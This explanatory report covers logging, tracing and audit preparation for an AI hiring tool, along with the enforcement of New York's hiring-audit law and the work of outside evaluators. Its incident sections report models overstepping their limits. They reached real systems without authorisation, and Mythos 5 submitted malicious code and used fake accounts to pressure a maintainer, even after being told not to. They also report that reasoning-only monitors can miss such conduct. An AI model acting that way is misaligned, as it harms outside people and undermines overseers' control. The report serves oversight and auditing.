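Tamper-evident logs can also make erasure harder, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. A firm can encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted text. If the firm destroys every copy of the key when the retention period ends, including those in backups, nobody can read the data and the chain stays intact.

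### When an agent does the work

So far the tool has sent each CV to a model once and received one score. Suppose a later release is an agent that chooses its own steps, looks things up and hands tasks to other agents. The log would then have to record which step caused which, because the tool works on many applications at once and one step can trigger several others, so a list of events in time order wouldn't be enough.

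Engineers do this with a trace, which gives one task a single identifier and records each step along with the step that started it. The trace should also show whose authority the agent was using. In this example, a recruiter has given it permission to read and score applications for one job:

| Step | Caused by | What happened | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Recruiter R-07 starts screening for job 311 | Recruiter's role at the employer |
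| 2 | 1 | Agent reads an application | Permission P-52: read and score for job 311 |
| 3 | 2 | Agent asks a second agent to check a foreign degree | P-52, limited to qualifications |
| 4 | 3 | Second agent searches the qualifications table | P-52, limited to qualifications |
| 5 | 2 | Agent returns a score of 57 | P-52 |
| 6 | 5 | Agent tries to email a rejection; software blocks it | None |

The last column shows that in step 6 the agent tried to do something nobody had authorised. Without that column, the step would look like an ordinary technical error. The second agent should receive only the part of the permission it needs, and the trace should record that limit.

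OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting operating data from software, has naming conventions for the fields in such traces. They cover calls to models, agents and tools, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response, which helps when a host's model name is only an alias. The conventions mainly describe technical operations, so the firm would probably need its own fields for permissions and human approvals. They have changed repeatedly, so the firm should record which version it used.

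Engineers built tracing mainly to find faults, and many systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the firm kept one trace in ten, the applicant's would have a 90% chance of being missing. The conventions also make recording the text of prompts and answers optional. This protects privacy, but the firm then has to decide which text it needs to reconstruct a decision.

Logging an agent's 50 steps takes up 400 kB, more than the CV itself. Much of that may be repeated copies of the CV, since agents often send the model the whole conversation at each step. Storing the text once and referring to it by hash saves space and leaves only one copy to erase.

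### What developers' own logs have revealed

Little published evidence shows what deployed systems log. Azarang's survey of release software covers what platforms record about versions and approvals, but not what finished products record about the people they assess. Recent incidents at AI developers and testers give a partial view, though they involved tests rather than products in ordinary use.

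Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit evaluator, and identified a fourth case in them, from January.

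Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic ran the search itself, using its own model, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

Anthropic had kept the transcripts but had trouble telling which tests had been online. A log should therefore record the settings a system actually ran with as well as the intended ones. Retention also mattered, because if the company had deleted everything after six months, the January transcripts would have been gone before anyone found them in August.

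### Reconstructing the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a more detailed investigation, the *Incident Report*. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. The report found that agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

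The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring, not the run logs, detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and has since said that it is introducing some. This is a reason for the screening firm to have software check the log every day, for example for scores from an unapproved configuration.

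AISI staff later reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, so they could report how often the behaviour occurred as well as describe the worst case. They could also test whether a faulty task description explained the behaviour. In a number of runs, it had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in some runs the agent went beyond the rules even when it had the instructions it needed, so the fault cannot fully explain the behaviour.

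AISI's researchers then used the records for experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) condensed the transcript of the most serious run into a summary that stopped just before a key action. They edited the summary, changing one thing at a time or several together, and let the model continue from there with a simulator in place of the real internet. This let them see which information affected the model's behaviour.

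The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample that included all 16, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

For such experiments, the researchers had to know both what the model did and what information it had received before each step, including the output of its tools. Long-running agents often replace earlier steps with a summary, so firms that use such agents should keep the summaries too. Otherwise, an investigator may assume the agent could still see a warning that the summary left out.

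The method has limits. A resumed run is not the original run, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments for that reason. The records were also not enough to determine what Mythos 5 had understood at the time.

Written reasoning was also unreliable. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the resumed runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also often gave invalid reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. A monitor that read only the reasoning could miss the problem or accept those reasons, so an agent's log also needs to record its actions and their results.

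The investigation also offers a practical way to share sensitive logs. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted versions. Both organisations published their own analyses, and AISI is giving METR access for an independent review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, which matches AISI's count. The screening firm could similarly show the applicant's full entries to the authority investigating her complaint and give the employer's auditor a copy with codes in place of names.

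## Preparing for an audit

A firm is ready for an audit when it can produce complete, trustworthy records on request without having to rebuild them. A regulator investigating the applicant's complaint would start from her score. An auditor working for the employer might never look at her case, and would ask how the firm approves releases in general. The firm should check in advance whether its records can satisfy both.

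### Who may examine the firm

| Examination | Examiner | What the examiner wants to see | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Staff who did not build the tool, or a reviewer the firm hires | Potentially everything, including code and failed tests | Findings for management |
| Self-assessment under the AI Act | The provider | Quality system, technical documentation, development process, monitoring plan | Declaration of conformity |
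| Notified body's assessment | An independent body that a member state has designated | Quality system, technical documentation, models, datasets | Certificate or refusal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | Policies, and proof that staff follow them | Certificate for the organisation |
| Customer's review | The employer or its auditor | Whatever the contract allows, such as test results and the employer's own logs | Renewed, changed or cancelled contract |
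| Regulator's request | A market surveillance authority | Documents, data and logs that bear on conformity | Correction, withdrawal or fine |

Providers need a notified body mainly for AI in products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. According to Naderi and colleagues, the body assesses and monitors the quality system, reviews the technical documentation, and verifies models and datasets. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own.

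The firm assesses the CV-screening tool itself, under Annex VI of the AI Act. It checks its quality system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The managing director then signs the declaration of conformity, and the firm adds the CE marking, which shows that a product complies with EU rules.

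No outsider has to check any of this before the tool reaches an employer, so the first independent reader may be an authority responding to a complaint. The Act does not prohibit the head of product from assessing a tool they approved, but the outside reviewer who already reports to the firm's board would be a better choice.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is optional. A certification body normally reads the firm's documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the firm follows its procedures. It returns for smaller checks each year until the certificate expires after three years. The standard also requires the firm to run internal audits, and the certification body will ask for their results. The certificate covers the organisation, not the tool, so it cannot replace the self-assessment.

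A regulator can demand much more than a customer can. If it gives reasons, it can require the firm to hand over all the documents needed to demonstrate conformity and the logs the firm controls. It can also require the source code, but only if it needs the code to judge conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

### How auditors weigh evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules on how far to trust different kinds of evidence. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on auditing financial controls, *AS 2201*, ranks four ways to test a control, which is a check that should prevent or catch errors. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and shows how an auditor could use each to test the firm's rule against releasing untested versions.

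| Method | What the auditor would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of product how releases work | People may describe what should happen |
| Observation | Watch the team approve a release | It covers one occasion, and people may behave differently when watched |
| Inspection | Read past approvals, test reports and hashes | Records may be incomplete or false |
| Re-performance | Recalculate the hashes or run the 1,000 test CVs again | The old configuration must still exist |

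Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. These rules concern financial reporting, but Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, lists the same four methods among the techniques for assurance work in general.

Repeating a test gives an auditor the strongest evidence, but for a product built on a hosted model, this evidence is also the first to be lost. Once the host withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the tests run on it, and the auditor has to rely on the test report. The firm could therefore ask its outside reviewer to rerun part of each important test while the model is still available.

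Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence, information from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than information from inside the company, and originals are more reliable than copies. An auditor who uses the company's own records has to test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. If the company exports its log to a spreadsheet, the auditor should ask how it made the export and whether any rows are missing.

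The same standard covers electronic information that a company received from someone else, because the company could have changed it. The auditor would want to know how the firm received and stored the host's notices of model changes, and could ask the host for its own copies. AUASB also counts management's refusal to provide a requested statement as audit evidence.

Records made at the time are better evidence than later reconstructions. According to the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), the British standard for auditors' own files, documentation prepared after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation prepared during it. People forget details, and knowing the outcome can change how they explain earlier decisions. For example, if a February release led to a complaint, an engineer who writes in September about why it seemed safe will already know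 about that complaint.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body that represents audit firms, advises that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor needs to see how the reviewer looked for problems and dealt with any they found. If the head of product signed test report TR-112 on the right day but without comment, the auditor can't tell whether they noticed that applicants with employment gaps did slightly worse. A dated question about that difference, with the test lead's answer, would be much better evidence.

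### Setting the scope and freezing the list

Preparation starts with writing down which system, releases, period, requirements and companies the audit will cover. Naderi and colleagues recommend making an inventory of all the organisation's AI systems, with their purposes, data sources and risk levels. Even a firm with one product should do this, because its staff may be using other models, such as one that customer support uses to summarise complaints.

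Suppose the employer plans to review the tool in June 2028. The firm sets the scope to cover every release used between 1 January and 30 April, under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the Act. It should fix the dates before anyone looks at the records, or it may be tempted to leave out a bad month.

The firm then freezes the evidence list by saving a read-only copy with its date and hash. Work on the product continues, but any record added or changed during preparation goes on a separate list, so the auditor can see what existed beforehand. The firm should also pause deletion of any records the auditor has requested, without keeping every applicant's data indefinitely.

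Auditors also have a deadline for assembling their own final files. British auditors have 60 days after signing their report. The PCAOB has cut its deadline from 45 days to 14. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper alterations and lets inspections begin sooner. The screening firm could likewise allow itself two weeks between freezing the list and handing it over.

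### Tracing in both directions

The team then rehearses the audit, with someone who did not build the tool acting as the auditor. In one version, which accountants call a walkthrough, the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them questions along the way.

For the screening tool, the backward trace starts with a decision. Here it is for the applicant:

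1. The employer's list of applications contains A-18852.
2. The firm's log gives that application a score of 57 on 9 March, with the hash of the running configuration.
3. The settings saved with that hash show instructions with the hash c41e.
4. The approval of 17 February covers instructions with the hash 3f9a.
5. Test report TR-112 also covers 3f9a.

The trace fails at step 4 because neither the approval nor the test covers the instructions used to score her, although every document is genuine and easy to find. The engineer who edited the instructions could probably explain this in a minute, but they might have left the firm by September, so the trace should be done without their help.

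The forward trace starts with a requirement, such as the firm's claim that every score produces a log entry. The rehearsal auditor opens the logging test for each release and reruns it. A backward trace would probably miss a requirement that had no test, because nothing in the applicant's records would lead the auditor to the gap.

The firm can check every row of a 90-row evidence list, but 160,000 decisions over four months are too many to check individually, so it needs a sample.

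### How many decisions to trace

Suppose 5% of decisions are untraceable. One random pick then has a 95% chance of being traceable, and the chance that 59 picks in a row all are is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.8%. The chance of finding at least one untraceable decision is the remainder:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.952

With 58 picks, the chance would be just under 95%. Rarer faults require much larger samples:

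| Share of decisions that are untraceable | Number in four months | Picks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 59 | 20 hours |
| 2% | 3,200 | 149 | 50 hours |
| 1% | 1,600 | 299 | 100 hours |

If all 59 traces succeed, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of its decisions are untraceable, but not that all of them are traceable. If one trace fails, the share of untraceable decisions could be as high as about 8%, and the firm should look for the cause before drawing a larger sample. One failure doesn't necessarily make the whole control ineffective, but according to the PCAOB, it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is failing than to show that it works.

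The sample must be random for this arithmetic to hold. The firm's monthly check of 20 applications deliberately includes some close to their deletion date, so three months of those checks would not equal one random sample of 60. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to everything else. Hand-picked cases, such as scores from the day of a release, are still worth adding if the firm reports them separately.

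The sample should come from the employer's list of applications, because the log may be incomplete. The firm should record how it selected the sample. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, on audit documentation, gives the example of a sample that starts with invoice 452 and includes every 40th invoice from there. For a random sample, the firm can record the list, the software and the starting number it gave the random-number generator, so that someone else can draw the same 59 applications.

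A random sample is poor at finding faults that occur together. If logging failed for one weekend, about 2,600 of the 160,000 decisions would have no entry. The sample of 59 would miss all of them about 38% of the time. The script that checks each application's six log entries would find the gap immediately.

### Correcting gaps without rewriting history

Each failed trace goes into a gap log with the requirement, the period it affects, the likely cause, an owner and a deadline. The right correction depends on what went wrong:

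| Problem | Correction | What would rewrite history |
|---|---|---|
| A test report is in the wrong folder | Add the correct location and note the old one | Replacing it with a newly made copy |
| The lawyer reviewed the host's contract in February but wrote nothing down | Write a note with today's date and attach the emails from February | Dating the note February |
| Nobody tested or approved the edited instructions | Test them now and record that they went live in February without a test or an approval | Adding their hash to the February approval |
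| A week of log entries has the wrong time zone | Keep the entries and add a correction that refers to them | Editing the entries |

The lawyer's missing note and the missing test may look the same because both leave an empty row. When auditors find such a gap in their own files, the PCAOB requires them to determine whether they actually did the work. They need persuasive evidence other than an oral explanation, though an explanation can clarify written evidence. The lawyer's February emails might therefore be enough, but a colleague's recollection of running the test would not be.

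Both the British and the American standard forbid auditors to delete documents from a completed file during its retention period. Anyone who adds something must record the date, their name and the reason. These rules apply to auditors, not to the firms they examine, but a firm can easily copy them. The firm should also keep evidence that contradicts its conclusions, such as a failed test, as auditors must. It doesn't need to keep every draft, since the FRC lets auditors discard superseded drafts and earlier copies of documents whose typing errors have been corrected.

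Some gaps go beyond record-keeping. The edited instructions may have kept suitable applicants from getting an interview, so the firm should tell the employer at once rather than wait for the June review.

### An earlier model for internal audits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a five-stage procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems before launch. The auditors review the system's purpose and possible harms, map the people and components involved, and collect documents against a checklist. They then test the failures that seem most serious, and compare the results with the company's ethical principles before agreeing on a plan to fix the problems. The audit can also end with a decision to abandon the product.

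The documents go into a design history file, an idea from medical-device regulation. The file should let somebody reconstruct the key decisions and events in development.

Raji and colleagues found that documents may be scattered across teams or missing altogether, a difficulty the screening firm will recognise. Auditors can require the product team to write the missing documents retroactively, or can write them themselves. This helps the audit go ahead, but an auditor who relies on a document they wrote is partly checking their own work. Each late document should show its real date and author, and someone other than that author should check it against older evidence.

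The paper acknowledges internal auditors' conflict of interest. It illustrates the procedure only with two invented projects (a child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth that detects smiles), so it does not test whether the procedure works in a real company.

### A third-party process tried on real systems

Kim and colleagues designed an audit process for outsiders and tried it on two real systems. Its four tools include a responsibility matrix and an interview protocol. The matrix lists six groups, from leaders and developers to end-users and affected communities, against the stages of a system's life. Its cells are blank because responsibilities vary between projects. The protocol has questions for each group, including how the team documented each stage and what would make the team shut the system down.

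The third tool is a maturity matrix, which describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. It covers 41 topics, such as data collection, monitoring and audit trails. The assurer grades each topic twice, once for the process the team followed and once for what the process produced. The first grade is based on interviews, and the second on data, code, models and documents.

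The fourth is a report template that turns the grades into a rating from 1 to 4, lists the interviews and documents behind it, and recommends how to reach the next level. One "lagging" grade limits the whole system to a 2, meaning below baseline expectations. If the assurer cannot see enough to grade even one topic, the system gets a 1, for inadequate access.

| | Private firm | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
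| System | Tags business documents for later processing | Helps allocate housing assistance |
| People interviewed | 4 | 7, including 3 end-users |
| Status at the time | Decommissioned | In testing |
| Main findings | Pressure from leaders to show AI activity; little evidence that the project was feasible; too little consultation of users | No concrete information for an end-user who wanted to know the model's effects; three successive development teams |

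Both organisations had more than 1,000 employees. At the private firm, the designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The system was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable at the beginning, when a team can still easily drop a bad idea and remembers why it made its choices.

The pilot interviews suggest where records may have been weak, but the researchers did not collect the data, test results or documents needed to list what was missing. A leader at the private firm said that no central team set documentation standards. Staff turnover left gaps in knowledge at both organisations, and an end-user at the agency struggled to answer questions about work done long ago.

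The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts from financial services, a car company and a non-profit, then interviewed them. Most found the process comprehensive, and they generally expected professionals to be able to use it. But one found it too high-level, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several worried that different assurers would reach different judgements. A lawyer at the car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

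A test this small can show that structured interviews uncover real problems, but not that organisations improve afterwards or, without a comparison, that the process finds more problems than an ordinary review would. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. They ran the pilots themselves, revised the tools between the first and the second, and found the experts through their own networks, industry organisations and referrals. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, a consultancy that sells assurance services.

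The second half of the process, grading what a team produced, remains largely untested. It would also be the harder half for the CV tool, because the firm cannot show an assurer the host's training data. A literal reading of the rules would therefore give the tool a score of 1, however good the firm's own records were. Three of the experts suggested adding a role for integrators or replacing some stages for companies that use another company's model. Until the process includes such a change, an assurer should rate the firm's work separately and state what the host withheld.

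### Continuous collection or periodic preparation

People forgot details in both pilots, which is a good reason to collect evidence while the work happens. In continuous evidence collection, software saves each test result, approval and configuration hash as staff produce it, links it to the evidence list, and alerts the owner if something is missing. In periodic preparation, a team gathers the same material before an audit.

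The main difference between collecting evidence continuously and preparing once a year is how long a fault can go unnoticed. Suppose an update on 1 February stops the tool from logging the host's model version. A daily check would catch this after about 1,300 applications. A team that prepares each December would find it after 400,000, and by then nobody could recover the missing field from the firm's records. Continuous collection also gives the auditor evidence from the whole year, and the PCAOB considers tests over a longer period stronger than tests over a short one.

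Software that collects audit records mostly checks that a record exists. It would accept an approval that says only "looks fine", and it can't detect a requirement the firm forgot to list. The software can also break without anyone noticing, since a dashboard shows no alerts both when everything works and when nothing is running. The firm should remove a dummy record once a month to check that an alert arrives.

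Periodic preparation makes people read the records and takes less work to set up. It suits contracts, role descriptions and other documents that rarely change. However, it concentrates the work just before a deadline, when staff have the most reason to make the records look better.

The firm should automate the collection of logs, hashes, test results and approvals, and rehearse the audit by hand every quarter. It should vary which releases and requirements it checks, because staff who know the selection in advance may prepare only those. Staff can then spend the weeks before an audit agreeing on the scope and arranging access.

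### Signs of staged readiness

Some firms will instead produce a convincing file in the last few weeks before the audit. The signs below justify further questions, though most can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| All the approvals date from the week before the audit | A move to new software reset the dates | Release dates on the live server; backups of the old system |
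| A policy is newer than the releases it supposedly governed | The firm supplied the latest edition | The edition in force at the time |
| One person signed 40 reviews in ten minutes | They read the documents earlier and signed them together | Comments, questions and changes from the reviews |
| No test has ever failed | The firm keeps failed runs elsewhere | The full history in the test software |
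| One release has perfect records and the others have few | The firm thought the auditor wanted only that release | Another release, chosen at random |
| The log begins last month | Older entries reached their deletion date | The retention setting and the employer's copies of the nightly hashes |

Auditors don't have to be experts in forgery, but the PCAOB requires them to change their planned checks or add new ones if a document looks altered. For the approvals, the auditor could compare each one with the date its release went live, because an approval from June cannot have authorised a release in February, whatever the reason for the date.

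A firm can have an honest reason for adding a control recently. It may have discovered in its rehearsal that nobody signed approvals properly, and fixed the problem in May. An auditor still needs to see the new control operate for long enough to judge it, so one approval from the week before the review would prove very little. The firm should give the auditor the date of the change, every approval since then, and the unsigned ones from before.

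## What outside examinations have found

New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, so hiring is one of the few areas where researchers can already check how often audits and records lead to accountability.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's AI hiring law covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

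The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of men and 30% of women scored at least 60 with the CV tool, the ratio for women would be 0.75. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool.

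An audit like this could easily miss the faults in the screening example. It doesn't measure employment gaps, so a penalty for gaps would appear only if the penalty lowered the ratio for a group such as women. The audit is also required only once a year, so if an auditor had tested the tool in January 2028, nobody would have had to repeat the test after the engineer edited the instructions in February.

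### What job seekers could find

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early field study of the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
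| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse jobs. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Public audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all they could find by early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

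Published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

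Employers have a financial reason to be selective. One violation a day at the highest rate would cost $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published ratios as evidence could cost much more.

### Why a missing report proves so little

The law applies only when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

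In the screening example, nobody opened the applications that scored below 60, so the score was the only factor for those applicants. If the employer were in New York, it could still argue that the score is only one factor among several, because recruiters are free to open any application. The log of unread applications would undermine that argument, but job seekers can't see the log.

The researchers use "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no report and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, and the legal position differs between them:

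| Possible explanation | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers how it uses the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit and withheld the results | Yes |
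| It sends notices by email or post | Not for the notices, but it must still publish the audit summary |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The study can therefore give the share of employers that visibly complied, but not the share that broke the law. Its main recommendation is to base the duty on a tool's purpose, regardless of how an employer says it uses the output.

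The EU AI Act comes closer to this because it classifies recruitment tools as high-risk by their intended purpose. A provider can claim an exemption if its tool poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons, and tools that profile people don't qualify. If an authority finds no technical documentation, it can ask for the written reasons, and a provider that has neither has no defence.

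### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The auditors interviewed officials, read procedures and complaint records, and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the number at nine of 12 and says the department received only two complaints in two years. One helpline worker told a test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

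The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies, which had found one problem. They found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. A single company could account for several of these. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

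All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The department's review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, some of which may have withheld bad results. The Comptroller's staff tried to find other employers by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them, and employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so there would be little evidence even if violations were common. The lack of resources was a better explanation. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint,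 but the Comptroller concluded that it does have this power, so waiting for complaints was at least partly a choice.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The changes could therefore improve its reviews of published audits without leading it to look at employers that publish none.

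WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained more money and staff, a research division that can handle data-heavy cases, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities. Most of these accounts come from firms that sell legal advice or bias audits and benefit when employers worry about enforcement, but their figures for the Comptroller's audit are consistent.

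The city's own use of AI raises a similar problem. According to City & State (2026), the Comptroller's office found in August 2026 that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### What incident reports show

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) covers more than hiring. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms. From 1,365 incidents, the study kept 480 that occurred between 2020 and 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes.

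Software then searched the reports, mostly by keyword, for signs that an organisation had met each of nine provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR. For example, it treated "recall" or "shutdown" as a sign that the organisation had withdrawn the system. Each provision that applied got one of four grades: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
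|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report, where one would apply | 82.9% |
| No evidence of a data-protection impact assessment | 99.6% |
| Somebody outside the organisation discovered the problem | 95.0% |
| The organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |

The paper calls the 77.1% "non-compliance", but these organisations were not breaking the AI Act, because its monitoring duty for high-risk systems was not in force when any of the incidents happened. News reports also rarely mention internal monitoring. As with a missing bias audit, the lack of a mention could mean that no monitoring took place or that nobody outside could see it. The paper acknowledges this and argues that both possibilities weaken public accountability.

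The 99.6% figure is even less reliable. Impact assessments are not among the nine provisions in the paper's coding table, and the percentage corresponds to all but two of the 480 incidents, although the GDPR applied to only 219 of them.

The study's software graded 87.5% of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered through their own monitoring as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the other 456. But it counted how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own fault was likely to get a good grade for that alone. The comparison therefore can't show that monitoring makes organisations more accountable. Mumtaz and colleagues add that the data are also biased because incidents that organisations find and fix quietly seldom reach the database.

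Small harms spread across many people, such as a few points deducted from every CV with an employment gap, are also likely to be missing because an ordinary rejection is not newsworthy.

The withdrawals are more informative, because they suggest that exposure can change what organisations do even when outsiders never see their records. In over half the incidents, organisations apparently took the system out of use, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. The true share may be lower, because a keyword search could count an article in which somebody merely called for a suspension. The withdrawals also don't show that anybody had to explain the original decision.

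### Assessors inside frontier developers

Some frontier developers have recently given outsiders much more access than the public or a bias auditor gets. METR previously worked from what developers chose to give it. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The developers that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

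In October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later OpenAI set out terms for four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
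| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion, because it has no veto. It can still withhold the evidence behind one. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

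Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The team has comparable access but less authority, because bank examiners work for a body that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. METR itself said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

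### A public claim and its private version

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what such access can reveal. The public version of the report said that AI was speeding up the company's own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could also read the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

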